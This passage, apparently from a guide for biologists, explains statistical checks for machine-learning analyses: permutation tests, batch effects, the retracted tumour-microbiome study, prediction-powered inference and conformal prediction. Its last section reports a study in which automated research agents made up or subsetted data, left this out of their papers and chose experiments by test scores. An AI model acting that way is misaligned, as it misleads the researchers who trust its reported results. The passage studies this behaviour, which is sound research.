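One dataset contained microscope images of ten bacterial strains, five resistant to antibiotics and five not. A network told the two groups apart with 72% accuracy, but 31% of the 252 possible ways to label five of the strains as resistant did at least as well (a p-value of 0.31), so the accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. In another dataset, of light-scattering (Raman) spectra, three models separated resistant from non-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* with 70% to 80% accuracy, but the p-values were between 0.8 and 1.0. In a third task, where the models had to separate strains by the antibiotic used against them, a simple network had a p-value of 0.105 and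 a better one 0.001, so a high p-value can also mean that the model is too weak to find a real signal.

A permutation test needs enough independent units. The *Staphylococcus* data came from five strains, two of one kind and three of the other. There are only ten ways to label them, so p could never fall below 0.1, however good the model. When the groups are equal in size, swapping the two labels throughout gives the same task, so the smallest possible p is two divided by the number of labelings. A biologist with three treated and three untreated dishes therefore can't get p below 2/20, or 0.10. With four of each, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

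Retraining a network hundreds of times is slow, but two shortcuts reduce the time. For the bacterial images, the full test took almost 11 hours. It took under 25 minutes with a pretrained network that turned each image into a list of numbers once, so that only a small final layer needed retraining. Where there were 6,435 possible labellings, testing a random 1,000 of them gave a stable p-value.

A low p-value shows that something in the images is associated with the true labels, but it may not be the biology. If the biologist photographed all the treated dishes on Monday and all the untreated ones on Tuesday, a model that has only learned to tell the two days' photographs apart will also produce a low p-value.

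## Checking whether the model has learned the laboratory instead of the sample

Suppose the biologist photographed the treated dishes on Monday and the untreated ones on Tuesday, and the lamp was slightly brighter on Monday. A network trained on some of the dishes can sort the others into treated and untreated by brightness alone. Splitting the data by dish does not prevent this, because the brighter lamp affected the Monday dishes in both the training set and the test set. The test score measures how well the network sorts these photographs, but it is not evidence about the drug.

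The lamp causes a batch effect, a systematic difference between groups of samples that comes from when, where or how people processed them. Scanners and cameras also leave marks, such as a faulty pixel or a speck of dust that appears in the same place in every image. Preprocessing can make the files differ even where the cells are the same, for example if a colleague exports the treated images with stronger compression or stretches the contrast of each group separately. These differences are often easier for a model to learn than biological ones because they hardly vary within a group.

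### Microbes in 33 cancers

The best-known recent case began in March 2020, when *Nature* published *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, by a team at the University of California San Diego. The team searched for microbial DNA and RNA in 18,116 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of sequences from 33 types of cancer, and trained models to recognise each cancer from its microbes. *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) says that most of these models were reported to be 95% to 100% accurate. Some used only microbial DNA in blood, which suggested a blood test for cancer. The study was central to founding the company Micronoma.

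High accuracy is easy to reach when a cancer is rare. Only 79 samples came from adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, so a program that always answers "no" would be right 99.6% of the time. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023) report in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* that after the team's strictest filtering, only five of the 33 models were significantly more accurate than a program that always gives the same answer.

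The adrenal model did beat the constant answer and found 96% of the cases, but it relied mainly on *Hepandensovirus*, a virus of shrimp and other crustaceans. The top microbe for prostate cancer is known from hydrothermal vents on the sea floor. An absurd feature is a good reason to look at the raw data, though it doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

### Human DNA under bacterial names

A sequencing machine reads DNA in short fragments, called reads. The San Diego team took the reads that had not matched the human genome and compared them with about 60,000 microbial genomes. But many of these reads were human. Gihawi and colleagues compared the reads from three cancers with a newer, complete human genome and found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads left in each sample.

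These human reads were misidentified as bacterial because of the microbial database. It included unfinished bacterial genomes that contained stretches of human DNA by mistake, and it lacked the human genome, which would have matched the reads correctly. For one bladder tumour, the 2020 data listed 327,985 reads of *Streptococcus*. Gihawi and colleagues found one read when they used only finished bacterial genomes together with the human genome. To confirm the cause, they built a database of *Streptococcus* genomes that included the unfinished ones. This gave 1.4 million matches in the same tumour, 98% of them human DNA. Adding the human genome to the database cut the matches to about 10,800.

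These errors may also have differed between batches. The archive had compared each sample with one of two versions of the human genome, depending on when it processed the sample, so the number of leftover human reads probably varied with the processing date.

### Values for microbes that nobody detected

The second problem arose when the team normalised the counts to remove differences between sequencing centres. None of the 79 adrenal tumours had any *Hepandensovirus* reads, but after normalisation 71 of them had the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 of the other samples in the archive had a value that low.

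Gihawi and colleagues then selected 66 groups of microbes and 12,803 tumours for which every raw count was zero. They ran the team's own program on the normalised values of those zeros. The typical model still identified 94% of the tumours of its cancer type and correctly excluded 90% of the others. For 14 of 32 cancers, the new model did at least as well as the original.

The normalisation was "supervised", which means that the user tells the software which differences to remove and which to keep. A simplified example shows how this can go wrong without any bug. Say two centres sequence ten samples each. Centre 1 has nine samples of normal tissue and one tumour, and centre 2 has one normal sample and nine tumours. The value for some microbe is 0 in every sample except the tumour at centre 1, where a stray read makes it 1. The software fits

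value = constant + tumour effect + centre effect

Tumours have values 1 higher than normal samples at centre 1 and no higher at centre 2, so the estimated tumour effect is the average, 0.5. Centre 2 has 80 percentage points more tumours, so its average should be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 higher than centre 1's, but it is actually 0.1 lower. The software attributes the whole gap of 0.5 to centre 2 and corrects for it by adding 0.5 to each of that centre's samples. Nine tumours in which nobody detected the microbe now have a value of 0.5, while nine normal samples still have 0. Classifying every sample above 0.25 as a tumour now gives the right answer for 19 of the 20 samples, compared with 11 for the best cut-off on the raw values.

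### The defence

The original team replied in Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They found human contamination in only about 1% of the genomes in their databases, but with 60,000 genomes that is still about 600, and a great many human reads could be wrongly matched to them. They also pointed out that the newer human genome did not exist when they did the original work, which is fair but doesn't make the old counts right. When they cleaned the data again with current methods, they still found differences between cancers.

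They replied, correctly, that the normalisation software had never received the cancer type. They had told it to preserve the difference between tumour, normal tissue and blood. But the software could still have marked cancer types indirectly, through the centres that the samples came from. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* that ten cancer types, including the adrenal one, came only from the University of North Carolina. The reply also doesn't cover the models that separated tumours from normal tissue, because the software did receive that label. In head and neck cancer, all 906 samples had zero reads of the virus *Mulikevirus*, yet after normalisation the normal samples had lower values than almost all the tumours.

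Sepich-Poore and colleagues had better evidence from analysing seven sequencing centres one at a time. Within a single centre, models trained on raw counts and on normalised counts recognised cancers equally well and relied on similar microbes. Differences between centres or the normalisation cannot easily explain this, but differences between hospitals might, because each centre received samples from several hospitals, and the mix of cancers varied by hospital. *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (gtonkinhill, 2023) tested this on bladder and head and neck cancers sequenced at Harvard, using the cleaned counts from Gihawi and colleagues. After corrections for the microbes in normal tissue and for the hospital, the two cancers no longer formed separate groups. Such corrections can also remove a real difference, so the result is not conclusive.

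Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, object to the test with zeros. (Both are also among the authors of the 2024 defence.) They used a common transformation that handles each sample separately and never receives a label. It replaces zeros with a tiny number, here 0.000001, divides by the geometric mean of the sample's microbes, and takes the logarithm. In their simulation, the typical geometric mean was 0.018 in one group and 0.0009 in the other. A microbe absent from every sample therefore got values of about

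ln(0.000001 / 0.018) = −9.8 and ln(0.000001 / 0.0009) = −6.8

The simulated groups did not overlap, so the absent microbe's value predicted the group perfectly. The prediction was legitimate because that value summarised the rest of the sample.

So a zero that becomes informative isn't proof of a leak, but this explanation only partly fits the case. The transformation reproduced the pattern for three of the four microbes that Gihawi and colleagues had highlighted, but not for *Mulikevirus*. A summary of each sample's own microbes should also vary between samples, yet 71 adrenal tumours shared one value to nine decimal places, which looks more like a correction applied to a whole group. Austin and Korem say that their analysis does not validate the 2020 results.

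### Two retractions

*Nature* retracted the study on 26 June 2024, with all its authors' agreement. By then it had 610 citations, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024). According to the notice, expert reviewers had examined both the criticism and the reply, and the affected conclusions "are no longer supported". Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* reports that Rob Knight, the study's corresponding author, called the retraction warranted but maintained that the main conclusions were true.

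More than a dozen other studies had reused the data. One, published in 2022, predicted patients' survival and response to drugs. Its authors could not reproduce their results with updated methods and retracted the paper in September 2025 (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, 2025, *Retraction Note*). Another journal published an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about a study of adrenal cancer.

The evidence that the read counts were wrong is very strong. It is less certain how much of the models' success came from normalisation, from differences between centres and hospitals, or from real microbes. Some real links between microbes and cancer survive stricter methods. Zhu and colleagues note that human papillomavirus, which causes almost all cervical cancer, is still the most abundant microbe in cervical tumours after careful filtering.

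*Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome* (Coster, Margalit and colleagues, 2026) reports the same normalisation problem in a later dataset on fungi in tumours. One fungus was the third most important feature for recognising prostate tumours, although 665 of 666 samples had no reads of it and the other had only one. Coster and colleagues then looked for fungi that vary with patients' age, sex or race, and kept only the 24 species that were significant under all 14 combinations of processing methods they tried. This protects against a fault in one method, but not against a batch effect that remains in the data under all 14 combinations.

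### Four negative controls

A negative control is an input or procedure for which a sound analysis should find nothing. Pure-noise images serve as negative controls for denoisers, and entrapment serves as one for identification software. Four kinds are useful for a classifier.

**Shuffled labels.** This is the test on false labels from the previous section, with "treated" and "untreated" shuffled among whole dishes. When there are too many possible labellings to try them all, the biologist repeats the whole analysis with m random ones. If b of the m shuffles score at least as well as the true labels,

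p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Adding one to both counts includes the true labelling as one of the possible arrangements. It also prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify. If four of 999 shuffles score at least as well as the true labelling, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

If the model also scores well on the shuffled labels, information about the test data is leaking into training, as it did when the brain scans were split by slice. *Hands-on training about overfitting* describes a class in which a decision tree scores almost perfectly on shuffled labels because the students test it on its own training data. But shuffling would not reveal that a model had learned Monday's lamp instead of the drug, because it breaks the labels' link to the lamp as well as to the drug.

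**Random features.** The biologist keeps the labels, replaces every measurement with a random number, and runs the rest of the analysis as usual. A score clearly above guessing then points to a fault in the procedure, such as using the test samples' labels to choose features. The replacement has to come before normalisation for the control to test that step. If every sample also gets the same total count, this version avoids Austin and Korem's objection to the test with zeros, because random counts contain no real sample composition for a transformation to pick up.

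To test whether the model can recognise treated dishes from the background alone, the biologist cuts patches without cells from every image, all of the same size, and trains the model on those. Blacking out the nuclei is less safe, because the black shapes still reveal the number and size of the nuclei. If the model reaches 90% accuracy on whole images and 85% on empty patches, the 90% is poor evidence of a change in the cells. The background can contain real effects of the drug, such as debris from dead cells, or a glow from the drug itself, so the biologist should look at the patches before attributing the result to the microscope. Low accuracy on the patches is only partly reassuring, since a difference in staining may show up in the nuclei alone.

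**Predicting the batch.** The biologist trains the same kind of model to predict the day, microscope or technician, using only images of untreated dishes so that the drug's effects can't help it. If the model succeeds, the images contain information about the batch, which is very common. This is a problem if batch and treatment are linked, and counting the treated and untreated dishes in each batch shows how closely they are. If 10 of 12 treated dishes come from Monday and 10 of 12 untreated ones from Tuesday, guessing the treatment from the day alone is right for 20 of 24 dishes, or 83%. A network that scores 85% does barely better than that guess.

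### Shuffling at the right point

People often shuffle the labels of the normalised table because it is quicker than repeating the normalisation, but this can make an artefact look highly significant. In the two-centre example, one cut-off on the normalised data correctly classifies 19 of the 20 samples as tumour or normal tissue. If the biologist shuffles the labels among all 20 samples and picks the best new cut-off each time, that cut-off usually gets only 11 to 13 right. Only 22 of the 184,756 possible labellings do as well as the true one, so p is about 0.0001, although the result comes from one stray read.

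The better test is to shuffle the labels before normalisation and give the software the false ones. The shuffle should stay within each centre, so that centre 1 still has one "tumour" and centre 2 still has nine. The software then makes the same kind of correction for the false labels, and a cut-off usually matches 17 of the 20. In one shuffle out of ten, the stray read belongs to centre 1's false tumour and the score is again 19. The p-value is therefore about 0.10, and the high scores with false labels reveal the leak.

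In this small example, shuffling labels only within centres would be enough to raise the p-value. Shuffling them across centres would miss the problem, even if done before normalisation, because it breaks the link between label and centre that causes the problem. gtonkinhill found the same in a simulation of 200 samples with no real difference between two invented cancers. When the cancers were spread randomly over four batches, supervised normalisation added no obvious signal. When one cancer was concentrated in certain batches, the normalised samples separated by cancer type.

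Shuffling early is essential for steps that use the labels in other ways. If a program picks the 50 features most related to the true labels, those features will usually fail to predict labels shuffled afterwards, and the result will look significant. If the labels are shuffled first, the program picks 50 features that fit the false labels and predicts those well too, which reveals the leak. *Local brain connectome parameters across the spectrum of clinical cognitive decline*, a good example to follow, shuffled the diagnoses before any analysis and repeated everything, including the choice of brain regions, 1,000 times.

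Sepich-Poore and colleagues also ran controls with shuffled cancer-type labels, and their models' scores fell as expected. But shuffling the labels breaks their link with hospitals as well as with microbes, so the fall does not show which the models had used. Shuffling the labels within each hospital would be more informative, except where a hospital supplied only one cancer type, because the labels there would not change.

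### Why software cannot separate what the experiment has joined

When the biologist photographs all the treated dishes on Monday and all the untreated ones on Tuesday, the data contain one difference between two groups:

measured difference = drug effect + day effect

If the treated count is 16% lower, the drug may account for all, half or none of the difference, with the day effect accounting for the rest. The data fit every such split equally well, and photographing more dishes in the same way only gives a more precise estimate of the two effects combined. A correction program that removes the day effect will also remove the drug effect. If the user sets it to preserve the drug effect, its result depends on an assumption about how much of the difference is due to each.

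When batch and treatment overlap only partly, software can estimate the effects of both, but less precisely. With the 10-to-2 division above, the correlation between day and treatment is 0.67. Correcting for the day divides the effective number of dishes by 1/(1 − 0.67²), or 1.8, so the 24 dishes estimate the treatment effect about as precisely as 13 would in a balanced experiment.

*Thinking points for effective batch correction on biomedical data* warns that batch-correction programs may mistake differences between groups for batch effects, and that supplying the group labels to prevent this can make p-values misleading. It recommends comparing the results with and without the labels. Supplying labels can also make a model worse. In *Cross-cohort generalization limitations in gut microbiome-based Alzheimer’s disease classifiers*, a correction program given the diagnoses lowered the average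 AUC on left-out cohorts from 0.640 to 0.493, which is no better than guessing. Without the diagnoses, it left the AUC almost unchanged. *Learning from drops* adds that batch correction, like any other step that learns from the data, should use only the training samples.

Breaking the link before collecting the data is much safer. With six dishes a week, the biologist can draw lots to choose exactly three to receive the drug. Tossing a coin for each dish would give an even division in only 31% of weeks. The biologist should also randomize the order of staining and imaging, and the position of the dishes in the incubator. A brighter lamp on one day then affects both groups alike, so it adds some scatter but no longer predicts the treatment. The biologist should record the day, instrument, operator and reagent lot for every dish, because the batch-prediction control depends on those records.

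If the experiment is already finished, the biologist may be able to measure the day effect directly by imaging preserved dishes from Monday and Tuesday again, together and in random order. This removes differences in the lamp and camera, but not differences in how the cells grew or took up the stain on the two days. Removing those requires new dishes, with both treatments prepared on the same day.

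## Turning predictions into a measurement with a valid error bar

Suppose the biologist divided the treated and untreated dishes evenly over the imaging days and now wants to report how bright the nuclei are. The tool measured 10,000 nuclei, with an average brightness of 52 units and a standard deviation of 20. The usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 20/√10,000, so the result appears to be 52 ± 0.4.

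That margin covers only the chance variation in which nuclei were sampled. If the tool reads 3 units too high on average, the true mean is about 49, and measuring a million nuclei would only shrink the margin to 0.04 around the wrong value. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes such intervals as "narrow but centered on the wrong quantity".

A good test score does not prevent this. *Towards Application-Specific Evaluation of Vision Models* (Chan, Brookes and colleagues, 2025) estimated the number of chimpanzees in a national park in Côte d'Ivoire from 413 camera-trap videos. Clips of chimpanzees lingering in front of the camera inflate the estimate, so analysts remove them. When a classifier did this instead of an expert, the estimate rose from 1,680 animals to 2,029, although the classifier had scored 88% on a standard measure. The expert's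 estimate had a 95% interval of 578 to 3,235, so the shift hardly matters in this small survey. But a larger survey would narrow the interval without reducing the shift.

### Correcting a proportion

Often the result is a share, such as the share of cells that are dividing. Suppose the tool flags a share se of the dividing cells (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves a share sp of the others unflagged (its specificity). If the true share is p, then

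reported share = se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p)

The first term covers dividing cells that the tool finds, and the second covers false alarms. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s:

true share = (reported share + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

If the tool labels 12% of cells as dividing, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected share is 0.07/0.85, or 8.2%. False positives account for 4.6 of the 12 percentage points. Because dividing cells are rare, a 5% error rate among the other cells distorts the estimate more than a 10% error rate among the dividing ones.

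Such errors also shrink differences between groups. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug-discovery software, shows that the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by se + sp − 1. If a drug doubles the share of dividing cells from 2% to 4%, this tool reports 6.7% and 8.4%, an increase of only a quarter. The derivation assumes that each error rate is the same in both groups. If the drug changes how the cells look, the biologist has to measure the rates in treated and untreated cells separately.

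The error bar must include the uncertainty of the two rates. If the biologist estimated them from 100 dividing and 100 non-dividing cells, and the tool classified 10,000 cells, the corrected result of 8.2% has a margin of about 4.7 points. The uncorrected 12% would have a margin of only 0.6 points. Almost all of the 4.7 points comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so checking 1,000 non-dividing cells instead of 100 would reduce the margin to about 1.7 points.

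*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to calculate such an interval by simulation. The study used a language model to judge whether two comments on a scientific paper made similar points. The researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time redrawing the papers at random and varying the sensitivity and specificity within their sampling error. They redrew whole papers because comments on the same paper are not independent, and the biologist should redraw whole dishes for the same reason.

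The formula can also return a negative share, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. If the tool flags 4% of the cells and its false-alarm rate is 5%, the corrected share is −1.2%. The AI-reviewer study sets such results to zero. A slightly wrong specificity can also make the share negative, so it is worth checking whether the specificity was measured on similar cells before setting the result to zero.

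### Correcting an average

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects averages. The biologist picks 100 of the 10,000 nuclei at random, measures them by hand, and calculates

corrected mean = average of all N predictions + average of (hand − machine) over the n checked items

95% margin = 1.96 × √(d²/n + s²/N)

where d is the standard deviation of the differences between hand and machine, and s is that of the predictions. If the hand measurements are 3 units lower on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 10, the corrected mean is 52 − 3 = 49. The margin is 1.96 × √(10²/100 + 20²/10,000), or 2.0. The 100 hand measurements alone, with a standard deviation of 20, would give a margin of 3.9, and the biologist would need about 385 of them to match the corrected result. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 checks. More automatic measurements would barely help,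 but 400 checks would reduce the margin to 1.1.

Survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and tested it on data with known true answers. In every application, treating the predictions as measurements gave an interval that missed the true value. The table shows how many hand-labelled items it took to establish a finding with and without the predictions.

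| Finding | Labels needed with PPI | Labels needed without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| Chemically modified sites are more often in disordered parts of proteins | 316 | 799 |
| The Amazon lost forest between 2000 and 2015 | 21 | 35 |
| Median activity of a yeast gene exceeds a set level | 764 | 900 |

According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), using predictions reduces the number of hand labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. If they explain half the variation, about half as many labels are needed. The paper's formulas become less accurate with fewer than 20 labels.

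Poor predictions can make the corrected result less precise than hand labels alone. If the predictions and the true values are equally spread out, this happens when their correlation is below about 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a version that gives poor predictions less weight, and claimed that its intervals "always improve" on hand labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that this is true only for large samples, because estimating the weight from a few labels adds error. For bell-shaped data with n labels, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(n − 2) for this version to improve precision, which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. Most useful tools will easily exceed this threshold. Mani and colleagues also warn that using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the margin of error tends to make the interval too narrow, which is a more practical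 concern.

### Choosing the items to check

PPI works even with an inaccurate tool, as long as the checked items represent the rest, so the biologist should let a computer pick them at random. When Song and colleagues simulated a study of house prices in which expensive houses were up to ten times as likely to be checked, every method they tried was biased, including the analysis of hand labels alone. Checking only the images that look wrong would be a similar mistake. A reference set with a disproportionate number of crowded fields needs the weighting described earlier. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) provides confidence intervals for weighted and clustered samples.

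The biologist must also draw a separate random sample of images to check from each experimental condition. With the drug that only dims the stain, the tool might count an average of 95 nuclei per untreated image and 80 per treated one, although both contain 100. Suppose there are 1,000 images per group, and the biologist counts 50 random images from each by hand. The hand counts are higher by 5 on average in the untreated images and by 20 in the treated ones, which corrects both groups to 100. If the differences between hand and tool counts have standard deviations of 5 and 10, and the tool's counts have a standard deviation of 20 in each group, the corrected difference between the groups is 0 ± 3.6, compared with 15 ± 1.8 before correction. Pooling the checks would add 12.5 to both groups and leave the false difference of 15 unchanged.

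These margins assume the images are independent and apply only to the dishes in the study. A claim about the drug's general effect also has to account for variation between dishes. The simplest way is to calculate one corrected count per dish and compare the dishes, which requires random checks in every dish. The correction also does not recover dim nuclei that the person counting by hand also missed.

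Finally, the checked items must not come from the model's training data, because the model's errors on those items would be unusually small. Song and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 labelled observations and reused 1,000 of them as the checked sample. For three of the four quantities they estimated, the 90% intervals contained the true value only about half the time. When the same 1,000 were among 24,000 training observations, the intervals still contained the true value more than 90% of the time. A biologist who fine-tunes a model on a few hundred images is closer to the first case.

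If there are too few labels to keep a separate set, the biologist can use cross-prediction, described in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The biologist splits the labelled items into several groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others. In a simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), 95% intervals contained the true value 87.1% of the time when the same 200 labels were used for both fitting and correcting, and 94.0% of the time when the labels were split this way. But in the house-price data, cross-prediction with a weak model gave intervals no narrower than those from hand labels alone, and sometimes wider.

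### What the correction costs

The largest test of machine labels used as data comes from social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from published studies, then used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones.

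These figures come from models that are more than a year old, and better models made fewer mistakes in this test. Baumann and colleagues also took the result with human labels as the truth, so an effect with p = 0.04 counted as real and one with p = 0.06 as absent. Error rates approached 70% near p = 0.05, where a second team of human annotators would probably often have disagreed with that result too.

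Corrections related to PPI brought false positives down to the intended rate, but they raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Much of this increase comes with having a valid interval, because the uncorrected interval was too narrow and made weak evidence look strong. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and machine labels without correction. For a small study, it may therefore be better to measure 100 items by hand and not use the tool. If the biologist does use the tool, the hand-only estimate is still a useful check, because the two estimates should agree within the hand-only estimate's wider margin of error.

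### Confidence scores and ensembles

Many tools attach a confidence score to each result, but the biologist still needs hand checks, grouped by score, to find out whether the scores are calibrated. A calibrated score matches how often the tool is right, so about 800 of 1,000 objects scored 0.8 are nuclei. The biologist can then add up the scores to estimate the count. If only 600 of those objects are nuclei, the sum is a third too high. To correct the scores, the biologist can use the hand checks to fit a curve that converts each score into the observed share of correct results.

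The curve holds on average for data like the checked sample. It can fail if the ratio of nuclei to debris changes, even if the nuclei still look the same. Suppose a score of 0.8 is calibrated in dishes with equal numbers of nuclei and pieces of debris, so the odds that an object with that score is a nucleus are 4 to 1. If the drug kills half the cells and the amount of debris stays the same, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and an object with the same score now has a 67% chance of being a nucleus.

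Users often discard results with low confidence scores. In *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data*, Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026) warn that this can bias a study if confidence is related to what is being measured, as it would be if a drug dimmed the nuclei. They kept all the scores in their study of deer body condition. Their model treats both the human ratings and the software's scores as imperfect readings of each animal's true condition. The software rated 104,464 images in about 40 minutes, which would have taken a person more than five months, but the analysis had only 92 human ratings to anchor those scores.

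The spread of predictions across an ensemble of models, which may differ only in their random starting weights, can serve as an error bar. This error bar is not guaranteed to be valid, because related models can all make the same mistake. *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery* (Amirian, Dale and colleagues, 2025) notes that the spread may reflect how stable the modelling approach is rather than how uncertain the data are. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) tested six ways of estimating uncertainty, including ensembles, on artificial data. All six were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary test data, but none of the deep-learning methods consistently gave larger uncertainties on unfamiliar data.

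### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does guarantee an interval's chance of containing the true value. The biologist measures 99 random nuclei by hand, sorts the tool's errors by size, ignoring their sign, and takes the 90th smallest. In the brightness example, that error would be about 17 units, so every new nucleus gets the interval "prediction ± 17". If a new nucleus comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value. The guarantee holds for any model, but a poor one gives wide intervals. Li and colleagues used a more elaborate version to set the margins in CHEM, their score for hallucinations in restored images.

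The 90% coverage applies to single nuclei, so the method can't replace PPI when the result is an average. It is also an average over all nuclei, and coverage may be much lower for some kinds. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, applied the method to photographs of seven skin conditions, where it returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of an interval. Overall coverage matched the target, but the sets contained the right diagnosis too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for ordinary moles. With only two classes, the method can meet its target by often returning both, which is uninformative.

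The ranking argument fails under distribution shift, because a new item is no longer interchangeable with the checked ones. If the drug doubles the tool's errors, an interval of ± 17 contains the true brightness for only about 59% of treated nuclei. Mehrtens and colleagues saw coverage fall below target when they applied a tumour classifier to images from clinics not represented in its training data, and when they changed only the proportions of tumour and normal tissue. Recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored coverage.

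Coverage can fall far below its target when the test data come from a new source. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), five kidney disease models with a target coverage of 90% reached 80% to 98% on test data from the original source, but only 21% to 25% on a second group of patients. *SteelAgent* (2026) reports that 90% intervals for steel strength contained the measured value in as few as 37.6% of cases when the test data came from a source left out of training.

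*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven datasets, with a target coverage of 95%. The table gives the average coverage of four of the methods. The last column shows the average interval width under severe shift, as a share of the full range of true values.

| Method | Familiar data | Mild shift | Severe shift | Width |
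|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Basic conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal prediction with a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 96% | 95% | 88% | 36% |

A Gaussian process is a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Its coverage was better because its intervals were wider, often too wide to be useful. The weighted method gives more weight to checked items that resemble the new one, and returns no interval if there are too few. Under severe shift it returned no interval for 85% of the points, so the 88% applies only to the other 15%. The ensemble's intervals were too narrow, but they tended to be wider where its errors were larger. An ensemble can therefore still help users decide which images to look at first, although images chosen that way don't count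 as random checks.

Most of the severe shifts were harsher than a change of microscope. In five of the seven datasets, the models had to extrapolate, for example to concrete older than any in the training data, and average coverage there was 46%. A closer parallel to laboratory work is an air-quality sensor on an Italian street. Models trained on data recorded before December had to convert its signal into carbon monoxide levels through the winter. Coverage was between 71% and 92%, depending on the method, and was already low in December. Tests on data from the earlier months had not revealed the problem.

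Lawal and colleagues also found that coverage can fall without any shift. When they calibrated on random rows of data from aircraft engines, coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 points lower than when they set aside whole engines. The cause was the same leakage as in the brain scans split by slice. The biologist should likewise calibrate on dishes not used in training, separately for treated and untreated cells.

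## Having an AI assistant or agent do the analysis

So far the biologist has chosen the tool, the settings and the statistical test. An agent can now make these choices. The biologist points it to a folder of images, asks whether the drug reduces the number of cells, and gets back a ratio, a p-value and a page of explanation. To produce these, the agent has picked a cell-finding model and a detection threshold, decided which images are too blurred to count, and chosen a test. The biologist is still responsible for these choices when the paper comes out, but did not make them and may not know the alternatives.

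Suppose the agent could reasonably use one of two models, one of three thresholds and one of two rules for rejecting images, and could analyse either all the dishes or only the later ones. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible analyses. If the drug does nothing, each has a 5% chance of giving a significant result. If the 24 were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The analyses share the same dishes, so the real chance is lower, but well above 5%. A person could also try all 24 and report the best, but it would take days. An agent can do it in minutes, and its report may describe only one of them.

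### Two automated researchers and an invented puzzle

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that can carry out a whole research project, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a puzzle so that the systems could not have seen the answers in training. Each system had to develop a classifier that accepts or rejects rows of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place". Luo and colleagues looked for four faults: choosing easy test datasets, leaking test data into training, reporting only flattering scores, and selecting results by their test scores.

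To detect leakage, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A classifier that has learned the rule perfectly then scores 80% or 70%, and a much higher score means that something is wrong. Neither system used the test data in training. But five of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs scored above that limit, three of them at 100%, because the system had used only part of the data or made up new data. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs. The papers it wrote for those two runs didn't mention this, and neither did some of The AI Scientist v2's papers.

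The systems showed no sign of choosing scores to make their results look better, but some of their choices were arbitrary. When Agent Laboratory had to pick four test datasets from a list of 20, it took the first four 82% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 chose datasets evenly across five levels of difficulty, but once its instructions included the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level.

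Both systems failed the fourth test. Each system ranks its own experiments to decide which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave the ranking step five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignores test scores would choose as before. The table shows how often each system chose the experiment with the best training and validation scores, and how often it chose the one with the worst, in 200 trials per condition.

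| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

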